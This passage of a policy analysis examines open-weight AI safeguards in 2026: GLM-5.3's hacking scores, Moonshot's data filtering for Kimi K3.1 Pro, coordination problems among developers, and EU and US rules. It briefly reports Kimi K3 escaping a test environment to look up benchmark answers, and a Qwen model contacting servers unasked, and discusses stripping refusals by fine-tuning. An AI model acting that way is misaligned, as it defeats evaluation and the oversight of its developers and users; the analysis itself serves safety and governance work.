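Z.ai had some reason for concern. According to the *GLM-5.3* model card, the model scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2. It also solved 130 of the 869 exploitation tasks in ExploitGym, a larger benchmark, with a six-hour limit per task, up from 39. Both models have the same base, so all of the improvement came from post-training, the training that follows pretraining.

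Z.ai intended part of this hacking ability. Axios reports that the company trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws by having it practise in controlled environments. The model card calls the ability "emergent" and says it developed faster than Z.ai expected. According to DeepLearning.AI, Z.ai wanted a model that could discover flaws, and got one that was also much better at exploiting them.

Z.ai released the weights on August 28. In *GLM-5.3* (2026), Cornelißen notes that outsiders can't judge what Z.ai achieved in the two weeks before the release. The model card reports no results from the safety work, and its score on CyberGym, a test of finding known software flaws, is the same 84.5% that Z.ai announced on August 14. Z.ai may have improved the model's refusals, which are easy to remove, without changing its abilities. When it announced the model, the company acknowledged that it could not control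 how people would modify or use it.

Defenders may have gained more from the partner programme. Z.ai says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, in software including the Linux kernel. These totals cover several models, so they don't show how much defenders gained from having GLM-5.3 two weeks before everyone else. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for bugs.

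Z.ai also added a safety condition to the GLM-5.3 licence. A company that sells access to AI models and has more than $10 billion in revenue over twelve months must pass a security review by Z.ai before using the model commercially. Z.ai decides what the review covers. Cornelißen points out that the clause affects only the largest cloud companies. Those companies are unlikely to carry out attacks themselves, but many people would use the model through them.

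The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash has an ordinary MIT licence with no such clause. Z.ai first offered the model anonymously on hosted services, under the name Ox Alpha. It published the weights in the same week that it confirmed the model was its own, and a day before it released the larger model's weights.

The delay did not satisfy critics. On August 17 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, linked to the GLM-5.3 announcement and warned that open-weight models with such hacking skills would probably accelerate threats significantly. OpenAI sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's. Cornelißen thinks the release helped attackers less than the headlines implied, because even the smallest compressed version of GLM-5.3 takes up 217 gigabytes, and anyone who can afford the hardware could pay $20 for access to a commercial model. Cornelißen acknowledges, however, that a commercial provider can cut off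 an attacker.

### Moonshot filters Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own services on October 23, 2026, and published the weights on November 4. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, mainly reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success.

As Moonshot scaled up training, its model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company traced the improvement to security tasks in reinforcement learning and security-related data in mid-training, a stage between pretraining and the final training. Moonshot removed both for the open-weight release but kept the general coding tasks.

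The company said its aim was "not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as quoted by The Indian Express. It said K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It also argued that open models help defenders, such as teams checking old software that rarely gets a security review.

To measure the effect, Moonshot trained another version without removing the data and ran both on its own test of exploit development. The test uses recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel and Node.js, with the software's usual defences switched on. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run code the model chooses. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (IT之家) and *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its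 hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) report the scores.

| Model | Tasks solved | Equivalent out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro, trained without the data removal | 90.5% | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| GLM-5.3 | 57.1% | 12 |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |

Maier welcomes this as a rare comparison of a model with and without a safeguard, and concludes that removing the data had a measurable but limited effect. Even that conclusion may be too strong. All five scores correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 21, so the test probably has 21 tasks or a multiple of 21. If it has 21, the released model solved only two fewer than the unfiltered one, a difference that could easily be chance. The improvement over Kimi K3 was ten tasks, which is much less likely to be chance.

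Outsiders can't repeat the comparison without the unfiltered version. The scores also don't show whether the safeguard would survive tampering. Moonshot filtered only the later stages of training, so K3.1 Pro presumably kept whatever K3 had learned about security during pretraining. Someone with the weights could try to restore the missing practice. An adversarial fine-tuning test like OpenAI's would give a better idea of how hard that is.

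Earlier research on filtering would predict this small effect, since hacking depends so much on general programming skill. Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, similarly concludes in *Closing in on Mythos 5* that filtering slows the growth of hacking ability but doesn't stop it while general coding ability keeps improving.

ExploitBench results support Moonshot's claim that it trails the best closed models. K3.1 Pro scored 74.7%, while three leading closed models scored between 83% and 100%, according to figures reproduced by IT之家. But a model that trails closed models can still be the most capable hacking model that anyone can download. Colville reports that K3.1 Pro outperformed every other open-weight model on cybersecurity tests by the firm Artificial Analysis, and that it refused no questions on safety grounds. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash did better on Moonshot's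 own test, so the ranking of open-weight models depends on the test.

Outside assessments can also go out of date quickly. In July, AISI and CAISI found K3 far behind the top American models. Three months later, K3.1 Pro, which was built by training K3 further, almost matched those models' July average on ExploitBench. The training took a great deal of computing, but K3's weights were already public, so another organisation with similar resources could have attempted it. GLM-5.2 likewise became GLM-5.3 through post-training alone.

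Removing the data seems to have hurt Moonshot little commercially. Constantin reports that the released model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. Moonshot also markets the model for financial work, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*, and few finance customers need a model that writes exploits.

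Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3.1 Pro does not include a security-review clause like Z.ai's. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* describes two conditions in the licence, both commercial. Companies that sell access to the model and earn more than $20 million a year need a separate agreement, and the most widely used or highest-earning products must display the model's name.

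### DeepSeek and Alibaba

DeepSeek has discussed a similar step. At the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen in early November 2026, one of its researchers acknowledged that open release could amplify AI's safety problems and said the company was exploring whether to restrict some of its models' abilities. The researcher added that closed models also carry security risks. Colville, who reports the remarks, gives no timetable or method, so this does not yet count as adoption.

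Alibaba's Qwen models refuse some questions in Artificial Analysis's cybersecurity tests, while K3.1 Pro refused none. That may make Qwen harder to misuse on a hosted service, but the difference matters much less for someone who downloads the weights.

Outsiders found another kind of problem in a Qwen model after its release. When the research firm Cohere Labs tested Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the model tried to send a short line of text to an Alibaba server in fewer than one in 100,000 tasks. It also tried to download files from another Alibaba server without being asked. Several security companies reproduced the behaviour and thought it was more likely an accident than a deliberate backdoor, though they couldn't rule out a backdoor. One of them, Zenity Labs, found no clear trigger, which a backdoor would normally have, and suspected a fault in training. Developers can easily miss behaviour this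 rare when they test a model before release.

### Why developers acted

Z.ai and Moonshot each said that its model's hacking ability had grown as the company scaled up post-training, and that it had added its safeguard in response. Both had included security tasks in that training. Other developers could easily leave such tasks out, but Moonshot's results suggest that this would have a small effect at best.

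Outside pressure may also have mattered, especially for Moonshot. In July, the White House accused the company of using banned Nvidia chips, and AISI and CAISI reported that K3's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting attacks. In August, K3 drew scrutiny for escaping a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online, and Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3. In September, Z.ai and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, published a report that Colville says recommended data filtering as a possible safeguard for open models. Any of these events could have influenced Moonshot, but the timing alone doesn't show that one did.

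China's proposed export controls are a less likely cause. The draft rules, which would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware, appeared only a week before Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro. Moonshot must have decided what to remove before it finished training the model, so the draft could have prompted that decision only if Moonshot knew about it in advance.

A delay between launching a model and publishing its weights is weak evidence of safety work. Moonshot waited 11 days to publish K3's weights and 12 days to publish K3.1 Pro's, and its stated reason for the K3 delay was technical. Z.ai's two-week security delay may therefore have been a small sacrifice, since a rival was already waiting almost as long for other reasons.

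Neither Z.ai nor Moonshot has yet shown that it will repeat its safeguard. In its December 1 comparison, Amazon still chose GLM-5.3 and K3.1 Pro to represent the two companies. Z.ai applied its delay to the large model but not to Flash. Moonshot's stated aim would allow each new release to be better at hacking than the last, as long as closed models improve too.

The safeguards that Z.ai and Moonshot announced also dealt only with hacking, although both CAISI and SaferAI had found weak protection on biology in Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Moonshot used filtering against hacking, where it is least likely to work. Filtering has worked better for biology in published experiments.

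## Does a safeguard help if some developers do not adopt it?

Anyone who wants to misuse an open-weight model can choose which one to download. If nine developers filter dangerous biology out of their training data and a tenth doesn't, the obvious choice is the tenth developer's model. A holdout is a developer whose models are comparably capable but lack the safeguard. One holdout can undo much of the others' work against a determined misuser, but some of a safeguard's benefits don't depend on what other developers do.

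### The weakest link

Economists call this kind of protection a weakest-link public good. A public good benefits people whether or not they helped to provide it. The amount available often depends on the sum of everyone's contributions, but for a weakest-link good it depends on the smallest contribution. For example, water gets past a town's flood wall at the lowest section, so raising the rest of the wall achieves nothing. For a best-shot good, such as the search for a cure that one laboratory will find first, only the largest contribution counts.

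People free ride less in the weakest-link case than one might expect. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer predicted that free riding would be lowest for weakest-link goods and highest for best-shot goods, and their experiments strongly confirmed this. Someone who neglects their section of a flood wall gets flooded too. A developer has less reason to do its part, because skipping a safeguard saves it time and money while most of the harm falls on strangers. Once one section of the wall is clearly going to stay low, the other builders also have little reason to raise theirs.

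### The unilateralist's curse

A developer that does not adopt a safeguard may also have good intentions. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group in which any member can take a step that affects everyone, and each member acts only if they believe the step would do more good than harm. Some will overestimate its value. The most optimistic member's estimate determines whether the step is taken, so a larger group is more likely to contain someone optimistic enough to take it by mistake.

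In their model, a step has a true value *V*. Each of *N* agents estimates it with an independent random error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If *F*(*x*) is the probability that an error is below *x*, the chance that at least one agent goes ahead is 1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*. Suppose the errors are normally distributed and the step is harmful, with a true value one standard deviation of the errors below zero. A single agent would wrongly go ahead about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one does is about 50% with four agents and 82% with ten.

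Publishing a dangerous model fits this description. The reverse case, which Bostrom and colleagues call spoiling, is rejecting a safeguard that works only if everyone adopts it. They illustrate it with the Norse god Baldr, who could leave the underworld only if everything in the world wept for him, and one giantess refused. In the same way, the developer that thinks least of such a safeguard can block it for everyone.

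The model assumes that agents make mistakes independently. AI developers read the same research and run many of the same tests, so they probably tend to make the same mistakes, which makes the number of developers matter less. The model also leaves out profit, which gives developers another reason to go ahead.

Agents who know about the unilateralist's curse can correct for it by demanding stronger evidence before they act alone. In one version of the model, each of four agents should go ahead only if their estimate of the action's value is at least one standard deviation above zero. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, likewise treats the curse as a problem for agents who fail to allow for it. To make this correction, a developer would have to accept that its own confidence might be mistaken. National laws can solve the problem among one country's developers,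 but Bostrom and colleagues point out that it then arises between countries, where the most permissive government determines the outcome.

They also concede that people who defied a consensus have often turned out to be right, a point that *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses to defend unilateral action. Supporters of open release could argue that a lone publisher may be the only one to see a model's benefits correctly. However, too much caution is easier to correct than too little, because a developer can publish an unfiltered model later but can't take it back once it is out.

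### How likely is complete adoption?

Suppose ten developers each independently adopt a safeguard with probability 0.9. On average nine of them adopt it, but the chance that all ten do is 0.9^10, or about 0.35, so there is about a 65% chance that at least one does not. For complete adoption to be 90% likely, each developer would have to adopt with a probability of about 0.99.

The result changes a great deal if developers copy one another, or if only a few of them have models capable enough to matter.

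| How developers decide | Chance that all adopt | Chance that none adopt |
|---|---|---|
| Ten decide independently | 35% | 1 in 10 billion |
| Ten copy a single leader | 90% | 10% |
| Two groups of five each copy their own leader | 81% | 1% |
| Ten drop the safeguard unless all of them adopt it | 35% | 65% |
| Only three matter, and they decide independently | 73% | 0.1% |

Copying a leader makes complete adoption much more likely, but it also creates a real chance of complete failure. Copying a holdout only makes things worse, because a single refusal leaves nobody with the safeguard. Some companies' written policies allow for this. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six large AI companies' safety policies referred to risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI's policy let it relax its safeguards if a rival released an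 equally dangerous model without comparable protection. To do so, OpenAI had to announce the change, stay more protective than the rival, and judge that the overall risk would not rise meaningfully.

Three developers is the most hopeful realistic case, since few open-weight developers are close to the frontier at any time. But others catch up within months, and each developer decides again with every release. If three developers publish two models each, the chance that all six models have the safeguard falls to 53%. A model released without the safeguard also remains available even if its developer adopts the safeguard later.

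A 0.9 probability that each developer adopts a safeguard is optimistic, given how few have gone beyond refusal training even once. At 0.5, the chance that all adopt it is about 0.1% for ten developers and 12.5% for three. A safeguard that works only when everyone uses it is therefore unlikely to work, unless very few developers matter or they closely follow each other's decisions.

### What partial adoption achieves

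A developer that doesn't adopt a safeguard completely cancels out the benefit of others adopting it only under certain conditions. Williams and colleagues list three for misuse. Bad actors must know about the unprotected model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using it together with a second unprotected model. They consider the first two conditions questionable. They think the third is unlikely to hold because models with different strengths can do more harm together.

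Williams and colleagues were writing mainly about companies with closed models. The first two conditions probably hold more often for open-weight models, because their abilities appear on public leaderboards and people can often switch between them with little effort. Size can still prevent switching, since someone with only one chip cannot replace a protected model that runs on it with a holdout's model that needs 64.

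Partial adoption can also delay access to a dangerous ability. If the leading developers adopt a safeguard and the most capable developer without it is six months behind them, a misuser who can't defeat the safeguard has to wait six months. Defenders can use that time, but there is no delay if the leading developer is the one that doesn't adopt the safeguard.

Safeguards also make misuse more expensive and more difficult. Casper and colleagues think that someone with enough data and training can undo any safeguard in a downloaded model, so developers can only hope to make tampering "sufficiently onerous". The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that many users lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards, though highly motivated attackers remain a concern.

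Only one person has to remove a model's safeguards for others to use it without them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of Concordia AI and Z.ai, divides potential misusers into four groups. Ordinary users do not modify the weights and rely on published jailbreaks. Skilled developers can fine-tune a model on one machine with public tools, professional teams can retrain it fully, and the best-resourced actors have as much money, data and computing power as an AI developer. A professional team can remove the safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of text models specifically to disable safeguards.

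How much harder a safeguard makes misuse therefore depends on whether the people who defeat it share their work. Hobbyists readily share models with the refusals removed, but a group that had gathered dangerous biological data and trained a filtered model on it might prefer to keep the result secret.

The weakest-link argument doesn't apply to accidents. A chatbot that gives bad medical advice or encourages someone to attempt suicide harms a person who did not seek out an unsafe model. Williams and colleagues expect such harms to grow with the number of people exposed, so every developer that improves its model's default behaviour reduces the total. Alibaba's adoption would matter most for these harms because Qwen has so many downloads.

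### What derivative models inherit

A popular model's safeguards also affect models that others build from it. A derivative starts with whatever the original did or did not learn, and later changes can strengthen or weaken its safeguards.

Several studies measure how much refusal training survives when people fine-tune a model for ordinary purposes. They use the attack success rate, which is how often attempts to obtain harmful answers succeed. In *SafeGene* (2026), the average rate across five model families rose from 32.2% to 39.9% after fine-tuning. In *NeST* (2026), it rose from 44.5% to 53.8% across ten derivatives. The fine-tuned models still blocked 83% to 89% as many attacks as the originals, though the originals were not very safe.

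Individual results vary widely around these averages. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) compared several cheap fine-tuning methods and found that safety could improve, worsen or stay the same, depending mainly on the method and the original model. Safety fell by 2.58 points on average, which was not statistically significant. Only models built from Google's Gemma became significantly less safe on average.

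Safety habits that a model learns during pretraining seem to last longer. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied SafeLM, a small model whose developers had rewritten unsafe web pages as safer text, refusals or educational articles before training on them. SafeLM kept most of its safety after further training on school mathematics problems, while a similar model with only ordinary safety training became much less safe. But SafeLM was noticeably worse at general tasks.

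Shang and colleagues then used SafeLM to teach other models. Each student model wrote its own answers to safety-related prompts, and SafeLM corrected its predictions token by token. Training one student on the mathematics problems raised the attack success rate against it by 5 points, compared with 11.6 points for a version with ordinary safety training. That student averaged 48.2% on tests of general ability, while SafeLM averaged 27.4%. The method also worked on larger Llama models, with up to 8 billion parameters.

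If this works in larger models, one developer's safety training could help other developers without their repeating the expensive part. But the main experiments tested whether refusals survive harmless training. They don't show that a student model would lose dangerous knowledge it already had, or that its refusals would withstand a deliberate attack.

Derivatives of a filtered model also start without the knowledge that was filtered out, and most people fine-tuning a model for customer service have no reason to add virology. Bengio and colleagues point out that derivatives inherit flaws in the same way.

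### Which safeguards depend on everyone adopting them

Staged release can help even if some developers do not adopt it, because once defenders have repaired a software flaw, other developers' models cannot exploit it either. The benefit is greatest when the developer using staged release is ahead of its rivals. If an equally capable model is already available, attackers can use it to look for the same flaws while defenders are still finding and repairing them.

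Refusal training also helps if only some developers adopt it, mostly when people use a model without modifying it. A developer can learn about its own model from an adversarial fine-tuning test whatever its rivals do. Publishing the test method is closer to a best-shot contribution, because one company can develop a good test that all the others can use.

Filtering and tamper-resistant training lose more of their value when some developers don't adopt them. They are mainly meant to stop people who are willing to tamper, and those people are the most likely to look for an unprotected model. If a comparable unprotected model is available, these safeguards still protect less determined users and the derivatives built from protected models, but they do little to stop an expert. Provenance marks have a similar weakness, since someone who fears being traced can choose an unmarked model.

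### The marginal-risk test

Developers often justify a release by arguing that its marginal, or added, risk is low. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) gives six steps for assessing this risk. An assessor identifies a specific threat, describes the existing risk and defences, and looks for evidence that open models add to the risk. The assessor then considers how easily society could defend against the added risk, and states the assumptions and uncertainties.

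The group, which included employees of Meta, Hugging Face and GitHub, applied the steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete. In two worked examples, it judged that open models added considerable risk in the creation of fake sexual images of real people, because users could fine-tune them to depict a particular person. It judged that they added little risk in the automated search for software flaws, because attackers already had good tools. The second judgement assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. That assumption is much less safe now that open-weight models can carry out whole attacks on simulated networks.

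Thinking Machines relied on marginal risk when it decided to publish Inkling in 2026. But it called a finding that a model doesn't go beyond the most dangerous abilities already available "important but not sufficient". It also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and audio, or its ease of customisation, would make harmful abilities easier to use.

The small increases that Wallace and colleagues warned about can add up quickly. If each of ten successive models is 5% more dangerous than the most dangerous one already available, the tenth is 63% more dangerous than the model the first developer used for comparison, yet each developer can truthfully say that it added little. Williams and colleagues compare this to the case of a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have caused the disease. Each mine's owner can say that the worker would have fallen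 ill anyway, but courts in some countries would still hold all five owners liable.

The baseline can also depend on the least careful developer. Once a holdout publishes a dangerous open-weight model, that model stays in the baseline permanently, and the next developer can release something similar and report no added risk. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls judging open-weight releases against earlier ones a "slippery slope". *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns of a worse version, in which developers include in the baseline the models they expect their rivals to release, and each behaves recklessly because it assumes the others will.

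Whether a model is judged to add risk can depend on what it is compared with. According to *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, developers are inconsistent about whether they compare a model with the technology of about 2023 or with the most dangerous models already available. Thinking Machines used existing open-weight models as its baseline. Moonshot used closed models when it said that Kimi K3.1 Pro would not extend the frontier of hacking ability. Comparison with closed models is a looser test, because the provider of an equally capable closed model can monitor and ban its users.

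The framework that Z.ai helped to write has the same difficulty. Tse and colleagues recommend only light checks for models well below the closed frontier, but they also argue that an open-weight model becomes dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one. As the closed frontier advances, an open-weight model could cross that lower threshold while still far enough behind to receive only light checks.

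There are good reasons to keep the test, though. Without a comparison, an assessor might blame a model for repeating facts anyone can find on Wikipedia. Williams and colleagues criticise the use of competitors as a baseline, but still consider marginal risk a sensible measure in general, and easier to estimate than the total risk of a rare catastrophe. Withholding a model similar to those already available also denies people its benefits while doing little to stop misuse.

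The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) noted that stronger defences could keep marginal risk low even as models became more capable. Kapoor and colleagues also did not offer their test as a complete rule for release. It doesn't weigh benefits against risks or solve developers' coordination problems.

Developers could keep the comparison and add a risk limit that stays the same from one release to the next. They could report a model's risk relative to both the models now available and those available at a fixed earlier date. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review whether cumulative progress should change their threshold for release.

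The test can even encourage adoption as long as no developer holds out. If every available model at a given level of ability lacks dangerous biological knowledge, the first one that has it will clearly add risk. Once someone publishes that model, every later developer can use the same test as an excuse to leave the filter out.

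## What can governments require before weights are released?

A government could require holdouts, at least among the companies it controls, to adopt a safeguard before releasing weights. As of December 2026, none of the European Union, the United States and China requires a particular safeguard, such as data filtering, before weights are published. The EU comes closest by requiring developers, including foreign ones, to test the most capable models and reduce their risks. The US government relies on voluntary testing, which reportedly excludes open-weight models. China has started registering exports of advanced AI technology and has proposed a licensing system with an easy route for open releases.

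### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate language, images or video and its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP), or individual calculations. A model with about one billion parameters typically reaches that figure, so nearly every well-known open-weight language model qualifies.

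Developers of these models must write technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build on the models. They must also adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers outside the EU must appoint a representative there.

Open-source developers are exempt from the requirements to provide documentation and appoint a representative, but they still need a copyright policy and a data summary. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and architecture under a licence that lets people use, modify and share the model, and must not monetise it. DeepSeek's MIT-licensed models would probably qualify. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro probably would not, because its licence requires large companies that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 might not qualify either, because its licence requires the largest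 cloud companies to pass a security review. Developers could therefore lose the exemption by adding safety conditions to their licences.

The exemption does not apply at all to a model with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Commission presumes this risk if training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and it can designate other models with equivalent abilities or impact. The developer must then evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Protection from theft is much less useful once anyone can download the weights. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the risks developers must address, including biological and chemical weapons, hacking and loss of control over the model.

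The Act lets developers choose their safeguards. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) asks for measures that are effective, adequate and proportionate to the risk. An open-weight developer would have trouble showing that refusal training alone meets that standard, because people can remove it cheaply.

A developer that crosses the compute threshold can argue that its model isn't among the most advanced and so doesn't belong in the systemic-risk category. The Commission won't accept the argument that safeguards have already dealt with the risk. Filtering dangerous biology out of the training data would therefore not exempt a developer from the extra duties, though it could help the developer meet them.

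The Commission also expects the level that counts as "most advanced" to rise over time. An open-weight developer whose model trails the frontier by six months could use this to contest the model's classification, even if the model is more dangerous than anything available a year earlier. Marginal-risk tests have the same weakness. However, the developer bears the burden of proof, and the Commission can still designate the model.

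### When the EU's duties begin

Developers have to start filtering training data before pretraining, and the EU's notification rule can apply that early. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will cross the compute threshold, and the Commission expects companies to estimate their computing needs before the main training run. In principle, the Commission's AI Office could ask about the training data while the developer can still change it. But the notice only has to include the compute estimate and the method used to calculate it, and the developer doesn't have to wait for approval before training.

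It is also unclear how much the EU could enforce at that stage. The Commission considers a model's life to begin with pretraining, but the Act's duties apply to companies that place a model on the EU market. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, argues that this leaves a gap for models still in development. The gap matters less for a company that plans to publish its model, since it will have to show its assessments then, but by that point it may be too late to filter the training data.

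Outsiders can't tell from a model's weights whether the developer filtered its training data properly, but the AI Office can demand the technical documentation, which must describe that data. For a systemic-risk model, this duty applies even under an open licence. A developer that exaggerated its filtering would therefore take a legal risk as well as a reputational one.

The Commission's guidelines treat later changes to a model differently depending on who makes them. If the original developer trains a model further, the result counts as the same model. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by training the base of GLM-5.2 further, so if that base is above the systemic-risk line, Z.ai would have to keep assessing the model as its hacking ability grew. Anyone else who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the work uses more than a third of the original training compute. Removing refusals takes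 a tiny fraction of that, so someone who publishes a version without refusals has none of these duties. The original developer has to plan for tampering in advance.

These guidelines show how the Commission intends to enforce the Act, but only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret it with final authority.

### Which developers the EU can reach

The AI Act applies to any company that places a model on the EU market in the course of business, including as a free download, even if the company is based in Beijing or California. A developer could try to avoid the Act by excluding Europeans from its licence, as Meta did with some Llama models, but people in Europe could still get the files.

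The maximum fine for breaking the rules on general-purpose models is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with turnover below €500 million, the maximum is therefore €15 million, which could be a serious sum for a start-up. A company with no staff, assets or customers in Europe might not pay. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can also restrict access to a model, but it has much less control over copies that people have already downloaded.

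Developers can show that they comply by following the Commission's voluntary Code of Practice. The code's safety chapter gives data filtering and staged access as examples of suitable measures. Under the chapter, developers should also use safeguards that hold up against attacks such as fine-tuning, taking into account how they release the model. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties but must show in some other way that they meet them.

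As of September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 full signatories. Among the main publishers of open-weight models, Amazon, Google, Mistral and OpenAI had signed. Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai, Meta, Nvidia and Thinking Machines were not on the list, although the Commission says new signatures can take time to appear. Moonshot, Z.ai and Thinking Machines had each introduced a safeguard by the end of 2026, so a developer's absence from the list is not reliable evidence that it lacks safeguards.

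### Enforcement since August 2026

On August 2, 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties, and it sent its first formal questions to developers later that month. Accounts differ on the exact date. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers before the AI Office, gives August 24 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29.

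Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said one set of questions, on safety, went to about ten companies with the most advanced models. She said about 20 companies received questions about copyright and training data, while Mondaq reports more than 30. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that Virkkunen confirmed Chinese companies were among the recipients. She also said the Commission had sent guidance on how outside evaluations should work.

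The safety questions covered independent testing and the monitoring of models after release. Independent testing is much easier for open-weight developers than monitoring, because they see only what happens on their own hosted services. If a company's answers are inadequate, the AI Office can do its own evaluation of the model.

Open weights make that kind of evaluation easier. The Commission's Joint Research Centre is testing Chinese open-weight models on its own secure machines without having had to negotiate special access with their developers, according to LB.ua's *У Європі дослідники з кібербезпеки тестують китайські моделі штучного інтелекту* (2026). But a regulator can do this only after the weights are released. To test a model earlier, it needs the developer's help or access to a hosted service.

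Enforcement could also become a trade dispute. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies when it announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years. SaferAI had joined other groups in urging the Commission to use its powers early.

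### The United States

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would have required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but it did not restrict published weights. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, two days before it was due to take effect, and had not replaced it by August 2026. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) concludes that Washington has no legal tool for controlling weights. Chinese legal scholars have noticed that US law treats uploading weights to Hugging Face as publication, which puts Chinese models outside export controls.

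The government can still pressure an American company without a dedicated rule. In June 2026 the Commerce Department asked Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using two of its most powerful closed models, and later lifted the restrictions, according to KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*. A closed developer can comply with such a request quickly, but an open-weight developer can't comply once it has published its model.

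A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary programme for testing advanced models. The administration has disclosed little about it, but *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) reports that it apparently excludes both foreign and American open-weight models. MacCarthy considers the programme voluntary in name only, because a company that refuses to cooperate risks export controls or some other intervention. If open-weight models are excluded, their developers avoid both the tests and the pressure to take part.

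MacCarthy attributes the exclusion partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the newly formed Little Tech Association. Some officials had suggested restricting Chinese open models in retaliation for their developers allegedly training on American models' outputs. By July, according to Cheung and Wang, the discussion in Washington had moved on to banning open-weight models by country of origin or requiring labels that show where they come from. The campaigners wanted to stop such restrictions. MacCarthy thinks they went too far by winning an exemption from safety review, which wasn't necessary to defend open models.

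CAISI, the government's testing centre, can still examine open-weight models from the outside. It published its joint study with AISI of Kimi K3 four days before Moonshot released the weights. But Moonshot had no duty to respond to the findings and did not delay the release.

### State laws and free speech

Binding US rules come mainly from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that use more than 10^26 FLOP to train a model. They must publish a report on the model when they release it. The largest companies must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and the state can fine them up to $1 million for each violation. The disclosure duties apply whether or not a developer keeps its weights private, but the law doesn't require any particular safeguard. Huxiu reports that California counts computing used for retraining towards the threshold,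 and that Illinois has passed a law that also covers the development stage.

California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP is ten times the EU's. As of October 20, 2026, no released Chinese model had reached it, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that the largest had used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The EU's presumption of systemic risk therefore covers the largest Chinese models, while California's law covers none released by that date.

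State AI laws also face federal opposition. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. The order doesn't cancel the laws, because only Congress or the courts can do that.

A federal rule that made developers get permission before publishing weights would probably be challenged under the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In the 1990s the government treated encryption software as a controlled export, so people needed a licence to post it online. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued because he wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of federal appeals judges ruled that such code could be protected speech and that the licensing system unlawfully restricted it before publication. The court later withdrew the ruling so that a larger panel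 could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the larger panel could do so.

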